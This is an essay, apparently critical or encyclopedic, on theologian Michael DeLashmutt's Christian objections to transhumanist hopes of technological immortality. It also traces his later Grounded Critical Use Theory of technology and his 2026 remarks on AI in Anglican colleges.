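DeLashmutt, however, objects to certainty that computing will defeat death, and intelligent machines are only part of what that would take. Somebody would still have to record a human brain in enough detail, run the recording, and give the patient a good reason to think that she would be the one who woke up. Nobody has done this. Kurzweil always expected intelligent machines to speed up the research, so their arrival is evidence in his favour. It justifies more confidence than a cautious reader would have had in 2006, but it is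 far from enough for certainty.

Christians have made forecasts with dates too. Cole-Turner points out that the first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and that Lindsey thought in 1970 that the last days could come within forty years or so of the founding of Israel in 1948. When such dates pass, believers usually revise the timetable and keep the faith. Cole-Turner leaves open whether people who expect the singularity will have to do the same. DeLashmutt's own hope has no date attached, so the passage of time can't count for or against it.

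### Is transhumanism a religion?

The article has drawn few direct responses. The sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski replied to DeLashmutt in *Zygon* in December 2006, but he was answering commentators on his own book, *Nature, Technology and the Sacred*, rather than this article. Others took up the article's question independently. Six years later, also in *Zygon*, Tirosh-Samuelson argued that transhumanism gives technology the power to save, but she doesn't cite DeLashmutt. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) reviewed earlier *Zygon* articles on robots and religion and left his out.

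Geraci and Robinson summarise a theory that Geraci had developed since 2006. He argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their futures from ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both the ancient and modern versions, people feel alienated in a world divided between good and bad, and look forward to a new world in which they will have better bodies. In the modern version, the division is between mind and body, and the new world is made of computation. Geraci asks where this hope came from, whereas DeLashmutt asks whether anyone should hold it. A borrowed hope could still be a good one, so Geraci's history doesn't prove DeLashmutt's point. But the two agree that these futurists compete with the churches. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who promotes transhumanism himself, shares this view and predicted that technological immortality would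 "put religions largely out of business".

Most transhumanists would not say that they belong to a religion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the movement an extension of secular humanism. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, describes surveys that more than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association answered in 2004 and 2005. According to figures from Hughes that Villegas quotes, 62 per cent of members were atheists or agnostics, and 24 per cent called themselves religious or spiritual. Metanexus' *Toward a Transhumanist Theology* accepts that most transhumanists are atheists, but adds that they pursue immortality, bliss and transcendence, which people have usually sought through religion.

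The surveys can't settle whether transhumanism is a religion because, as Tirosh-Samuelson says, the answer depends on how religion is defined. If a religion requires gods and prayer, transhumanism is not one. She prefers to ask what transhumanism does for people, and concludes that it functions as a religion because it offers them meaning, a moral vision, authoritative texts and an account of the last things. She also predicts that it will eventually develop rituals, which implies that it had none when she wrote. Tillich defines religion more broadly still, as ultimate concern, which needs no god. On his view, an atheist's answer to a survey doesn't show whether he has a religion, but a sufficiently devoted socialist or football supporter has one too.

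Some of the evidence for hidden religion in posthumanism is poor. In *The Singularity* (2008), Zimmerman argues that posthumanists draw, knowingly or not, on theosis, the Christian teaching that humans can become like God. To show that scientists use religious imagery, he cites a stem-cell researcher who told a newspaper that reprogrammed cells were "the Holy Grail", but people often use that phrase with no religious meaning. Kurzweil is a better example, since he wrote that the singularity will "infuse the universe with spirit".

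DeLashmutt's objection doesn't require the whole transhumanist movement to be a religion. Tirosh-Samuelson distinguishes transhumanists who want to enhance people now, whom she considers straightforwardly secular, from those who look forward to immortality in machines, whose writing she finds full of religious themes. DeLashmutt's three authors all belong to the second group, so his objection need not apply to the first.

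The Mormon Transhumanist Association, the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association, is a harder case for DeLashmutt. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that its members look forward to bodies free of disease and ageing and to greatly increased intelligence. They support transhumanism on theological grounds, because they believe that human beings progress eternally and that God progresses too. DeLashmutt could object that a God who progresses is not unconditioned. But these believers start from their existing faith, so they have what he calls a theology of technology, and they still arrive at much of what Kurzweil hopes for.

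## The objection to the promised better life, and his alternative

DeLashmutt objects that using a machine to extend life only postpones death and is not salvation. His objection would apply even to someone who lived ten thousand years this way and never worshipped the machine. He argues this in both *Zygon* and *GOLEM*, and adds that pursuing such a life is selfish and devalues people who are alive now. The *GOLEM* version is fuller.

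### Postponing death

Arithmetic supports his point about postponement. Suppose the woman's body, or the file that stores her mind, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destroyed each year. She can expect to live about a thousand years, and her chance of reaching ten thousand is about one in 22,000. Backup copies would lower the risk, but she would have a chance of living forever only if the risk kept falling fast enough that the risks of all future years added up to a finite number.

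This argument doesn't apply to Tipler, because people in his theory have infinitely many thoughts before the universe ends. DeLashmutt therefore has to say that even an endless life can be the wrong kind of life, and he does dismiss Tipler's immortality as "continued finitude".

DeLashmutt takes his idea of the right kind of better life from Paul. For Paul, Christ made death powerless by dying and rising again, and believers can face death confidently because they expect to follow him. The Hebrew Bible treats a very long life, such as Methuselah's more than nine hundred years, as a sign of God's blessing. But DeLashmutt writes that "Christianity needs death", because the body must die for God to transfigure it. He concludes that a Christian who avoids death is in effect avoiding salvation.

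DeLashmutt goes further here than Paul does. In *GOLEM* he cites 1 Corinthians 15:12–26, which ends by calling death the last enemy to be destroyed. In *Zygon* he quotes the line about death being swallowed up in victory, citing it as verse 55, though it is verse 54. But in verse 51 Paul writes, "We will not all die, but we will all be changed." Paul expected some believers to be alive when Christ returned, and thought God would transform them without their dying first.

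The same chapter gives DeLashmutt some support, since Paul compares the body to a seed that cannot come to life unless it dies. But if some believers will never die, then everybody needs the change, and death is only the usual way to it. DeLashmutt could therefore say that nobody is saved by staying as she is. That would show that Kurzweil's longer life is not what Paul promised, but it would give no one a reason to refuse the longer life.

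DeLashmutt quotes Bonhoeffer's last message, "This is the end—for me the beginning of life." He describes it as written, but Bonhoeffer spoke it to a fellow prisoner as guards came to take him away. The message shows how a Christian can face a death he cannot escape. Bonhoeffer was thirty-nine and engaged, and nothing in the message suggests that he would have refused a longer life.

### Insulin and the reading machine

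Taken literally, DeLashmutt's argument would rule out much of medicine. He says that Christians should not postpone death "for an indefinite amount of time", and he counts medicine among the "anti-death industries". Yet he respects Kurzweil's inventions for people with impaired sight or hearing. He calls this work palliative because it relieves a disability, and contrasts it with Kurzweil's later search for a cure for death.

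A reading machine doesn't postpone death, but much of medicine does. Insulin can postpone it by fifty years. A diabetic who injects herself every morning doesn't plan to stop on any particular date, so she is postponing death indefinitely, and DeLashmutt surely doesn't want her to stop. He might say that he meant a postponement of centuries, but he would then have to explain why eighty years are acceptable and three hundred are not.

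DeLashmutt makes a stronger objection when he complains that posthumanists avoid death "at all costs", which faults their attitude. A diabetic can take insulin and still be ready to die, and there are things she wouldn't do to stay alive. But someone else could take an anti-ageing drug in the same spirit, so if this objection exempts medicine, it exempts life extension too.

### Is it selfish to want a longer life?

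DeLashmutt thinks that people who seek radical life extension set the value of their own lives against the lives of others. He says in *Zygon* that this underlies all three errors he finds in speculative science. He supports this by quoting the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who wrote that a person who has never confronted suffering or death has "no depth", because these experiences connect us with other people.

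Even if Fukuyama is right, the fault he describes is shallowness, not selfishness. A long life would also still include pain. A woman of three hundred could lose a child in an accident, and she would probably have buried more friends than any of us.

People often want to live for the sake of others. Paul told the Philippians that he would rather depart and be with Christ, but that they needed him to stay alive. Tipler, whom DeLashmutt includes in the charge of selfishness, expects the Omega Point to raise everyone who has ever lived. Christians hope for their own resurrection, and that hope isn't selfish because they also hope for other people's. A futurist who wants the treatment for everybody can make the same defense.

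However, offering a longer life to everybody creates a problem that DeLashmutt doesn't mention. In a population of constant size, the number of births each year equals the population divided by the average lifespan. Eight billion people who live to eighty leave room for 100 million births a year, but only 10 million if they live to eight hundred. The old would also keep their houses, money and jobs. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything, but the few young people in such a world would have a real complaint. This is a better argument than the one about depth, though it concerns the effects of long lives and doesn't show that anyone who wants one is self-centred.

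### People living now

DeLashmutt also accuses posthumanists of valuing people today only as a stage on the way to something better. This is hard to reconcile with his charge of selfishness, because clinging to one's own life and giving it up for one's successors are nearly opposite faults. In *Zygon* he blames the avoidance of death on "an obsession with the present", and two paragraphs later he accuses posthumanists of undermining present humanity for the sake of a distant posthumanity. The charge of undervaluing people today applies more to Moravec, who calls present-day humans "uncomfortable half-breeds", while the charge of selfishness applies more to Kurzweil, who advises living readers on diet so that they can survive until better therapies arrive.

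In *GOLEM*, DeLashmutt admits that Christians face a similar danger. Some theologians influenced by Paul also care more about what people will become than about what they are. Teilhard and Pannenberg found the meaning of human life in God's future, and Christians expect the resurrection to transform humanity. DeLashmutt is willing to call this hope a Christian posthumanism.

DeLashmutt thinks Christian hope differs from the secular kind because the future it looks forward to has already begun. Following Pannenberg, he calls the present "plenipotentiary", a word for an envoy with the full authority of a distant government. He means that God's kingdom already acts with full authority in the present, although it is not yet complete. Christians also believe that one human being, Jesus, has already risen. DeLashmutt notes that the risen Christ still has the wound in his side, which connects his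 new life with his old one. On this view, people today already share in the future they hope for, and their worth doesn't come from what their descendants will become.

This is a humane idea, and it explains why a Christian need not see a dying man as someone who failed to become posthuman. But it is a criticism only of futurists who have no other reason to value him, and DeLashmutt doesn't show that his three authors lack one. An atheist can think that the man's pain matters in itself. Belief in a kingdom that has already begun doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since plenty of Christians have told the poor to wait for heaven.

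### A Christian case for enhancement

Some Christians who favour human enhancement could accept nearly everything DeLashmutt says about salvation. Their best argument would go like this:

1. God made human beings to share in making and repairing the world, and told them to love their neighbours.
2. Death is an enemy, as Paul says, and Jesus treated sickness as something to heal.
3. Healing is worth doing even if it doesn't last. Jesus raised Lazarus, who presumably died again.
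4. Ageing causes much of the sickness that doctors already treat, and it makes little sense to treat each disease and leave the cause alone.
5. So people who can slow ageing, and can share the treatment fairly, should do so, while looking to God alone for salvation.

The first premise has a long history. According to The New Atlantis' *Redeeming Technologies*, Basil, a fourth-century bishop, and Hugh of St Victor, a twelfth-century theologian, thought that people help restore human life when they improve the world through technology. Hugh included medicine among the technological arts, along with making cloth and weapons, and believed that all knowledge leads to God. Their view supports healing more clearly than enhancement, because restoring health is different from improving on it.

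DeLashmutt could answer from Genesis, where God drives Adam and Eve out of Eden so that they cannot eat from the tree of life and live forever. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, read this as mercy, because death stops people from sinning forever. This is a much better reason to accept death than the claim that Christianity needs it. Death keeps a dictator, for example, from oppressing people forever. But this is an argument against living forever, not against living to 150, and the writer of Genesis reports without disapproval that Methuselah lived for more than 900 years.

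The case for slowing ageing therefore holds up fairly well against DeLashmutt's objections, but the case for uploading is weaker because the person being uploaded may not survive the process.

### Judging a technology by its use

DeLashmutt doesn't want Christians to reject technology either. He denies that it has an essence, because an essence would have to stay the same and technologies keep changing. He is arguing against the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Albert Borgmann and the sociologist Jacques Ellul, who in his reading all say technology has an essence that dominates the culture around it. He complains that they turn attention away from particular machines, where anyone who wanted to use technology well would have to begin.

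DeLashmutt wants Christians to ask whether a technology is appropriate. In the thesis he judges this by the kerygma, the church's proclamation of Christ, and by the care for others that it demands. He wants people to make such judgements in a community with shared stories and values, and to remember that human beings are fallen. Presumably this means they should distrust their own reasons for wanting a technology.

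He doesn't work through an example in either article. Suppose a congregation is considering a drug that slows ageing. Its members might ask who developed it and why, who can afford it, and what people do with the extra years. A grandmother might use them to bring up orphaned grandchildren, and a dictator to stay in office. Two congregations that recite the same creed could disagree about the drug, because the kerygma doesn't settle such details.

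DeLashmutt should withdraw part of his objection to be consistent with his own method. If a technology has no essence, a treatment that lengthens life cannot be selfish in itself. He can criticise Kurzweil's reasons for wanting the treatment, but he cannot condemn it before he knows who will use it and for what.

### Invention and the mind of God

In the abstract of the June article, DeLashmutt promises to ground human creativity in God's, but he hardly does so in the text. He returned to the subject that December in *The Technological Imaginary* (DeLashmutt 2006), a *Zygon* article discussing Bronislaw Szerszynski's *Nature, Technology and the Sacred*. Szerszynski had argued that the sacred never disappeared from secular Western culture, and that people still express it through practices such as environmentalism and alternative medicine. DeLashmutt praised the book's range but thought it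 neglected imagination, both the inventor's and the kind that produces science fiction.

To fill the gap, DeLashmutt turned to Friedrich Dessauer (1881–1963), an early radiologist who published a philosophy of technology in 1927. Dessauer thought that invention is the core of technology. In his account, an inventor who finally sees a device work feels "I have found you" rather than "I have made you", because the solution was already in the mind of God. Inventors therefore share in God's continuing creation. On this view, people can meet God through technology. That is far more than DeLashmutt had allowed in June, when he grouped machines with signs rather than symbols.

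Dessauer's view also helps Christians who want to slow ageing, because if every working solution already exists in God's mind, so does a working treatment for old age. But the same reasoning applies to the thumbscrew. Dessauer wanted technology to serve God's will and accepted that not every device reveals the essence of technology. Christians would still need some other standard to tell the treatment from the thumbscrew, and DeLashmutt already had one in the kerygma.

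*A Reply to Anne Kull, Eduardo Cruz, and Michael DeLashmutt* (Szerszynski, 2006) answered DeLashmutt's December article, the only one of his that it cites. Szerszynski agreed that technological invention is a religious experience, "a divine calling". He objected that Dessauer took one historical understanding of craft and treated it as true of all human making. He traced this understanding through Immanuel Kant, who held that we can never know things as they are in themselves, to the medieval theologian Duns Scotus. Dessauer believed that inventors do reach things in themselves, since their machines work. Szerszynski saw in this a tendency to make the human mind divine, which is close to DeLashmutt's objection to Tipler six months earlier. He made a similar historical point about science fiction, arguing that people attribute so much to "imagination" only because they have narrowed what they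 count as real.

Szerszynski doesn't refute Dessauer, because an idea can have a history and still be true. But Dessauer makes a claim about all invention, and the experience of modern European inventors isn't enough to support it. Different peoples have also solved the same problem in different ways, as with forks and chopsticks, which makes it hard to believe that a single form existed before anyone found it.

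Dessauer also looked for the "essence" of technology, although DeLashmutt had denied in June that it has one. DeLashmutt's thesis removes some of this conflict by placing Dessauer in "The Prosthetic School", which treats technology as an extension of human beings or of God, and Heidegger, Ellul and Borgmann in "The Essentialist School". DeLashmutt was objecting to the idea that technology has a fixed nature that controls the people who use it, while Dessauer looked for its meaning in its service to human needs. If the essence of technology is only what all technologies have in common, DeLashmutt believes in one too, since he defines them all as tools that extend human agency.

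Dessauer's and DeLashmutt's views still conflict over individual inventions. Dessauer thought that each invention has a form in the mind of God before anyone builds it, and such a form would be fixed. DeLashmutt thought that makers and users give a device its meaning. DeLashmutt can keep the idea that inventors share in God's work, but he should give up the idea that the forms of inventions exist beforehand.

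### Grounded Critical Use Theory

DeLashmutt is now dean of the Chapel of the Good Shepherd, senior vice president and associate professor of theology at the General Theological Seminary in New York. He also works for Co-Creators, a nonprofit focused on technology, creativity and Christian community, according to *The Rev. Dr. Michael W. DeLashmutt*, the biography Day1 publishes with his broadcast sermons. DeLashmutt wrote in *Faith, Formation, and the Algorithm* (January 2026) that he was completing a book called *Theology and Technology: After Intelligence*. It had evidently not appeared by July, when Religion News Service named *A Lived Theology of Everyday Life* as his most recent book.

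DeLashmutt's new book develops what he calls Grounded Critical Use Theory, which he outlined in his September 2025 talk. The theory is grounded because it places technology within God's creation, and critical because it examines the economic and political interests behind each tool. It is a theory of use because he thinks, as he did in 2006, technologies get their meaning from what people do with them.

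DeLashmutt gives five principles. Making tools is part of being human, and people build their sins and biases into the tools they make. Tools influence us most when we stop noticing them, as many of us have with our phones. They also change how we see the world. Finally, nothing is really "virtual", because every chatbot runs on computers that use electricity and water. He doesn't apply this last principle to uploading, but he could, since Moravec's uploaded minds would also need power and hardware that somebody would have to pay for.

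In 2006 DeLashmutt wrote that technology itself "may be both neutral and unambiguous", although its application is neither. In 2025, after mentioning how tools change people's vision and embed power, he said, "None of this is neutral." In January 2026 he again rejected the idea of technology as a neutral tool. His view has changed, but less than these quotations suggest. He had always said that designers help give a technology its meaning, so his earlier view already allowed for bias introduced during design. He now also expects tools to shape people whatever their users intend. For example, a building whose only entrance is up a flight of steps keeps out a man in a wheelchair even if its owners want to welcome him. The architect is still responsible for the steps, so DeLashmutt can give up neutrality without excusing the people who make and use technology.

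He has also moved closer to writers he once opposed. In 2006 he criticised Heidegger for giving technology an essence, but in the talk he cites Heidegger's description of it as a "way of revealing". He could now accept the broader definition of the theologian Herzfeld, who counts skills, attitudes and social structures as technology along with tools in *Theology and Technology*. He does not mention Dessauer in the talk. He says that in Israel's scriptures technology is a human legacy, fallible and capable of destruction, rather than a direct creation of God. He still finds God's Spirit at work in the craftsman Bezalel, who designed the tabernacle, but his account is much harder to reconcile with the idea that inventions were already complete in God's mind.

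He came closest to applying the theory to a real case in July 2026, at a conference of Anglican colleges in Manila. *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (DeLashmutt, 2026) described a survey of thirty college leaders from twelve countries, nearly half of them from India. Twenty-four of the thirty colleges already used AI in teaching. North Americans worried most about the environment and the future of higher education, while leaders from poorer regions more often mentioned cost and access. DeLashmutt paraphrased a Kenyan colleague as saying that what looks like a shortcut to one person may be the only path open to another.

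DeLashmutt concluded that refusing AI on principle may be a luxury for wealthy Christians. He wants them to ask both what a machine does to us and who might gain new opportunities from it. He did not ask the second question about life extension in 2006. A drug that added twenty healthy years would look like one more privilege in a rich country where people already live to eighty-five, but it would let many people in a country where they die at fifty-five see their grandchildren grow up.
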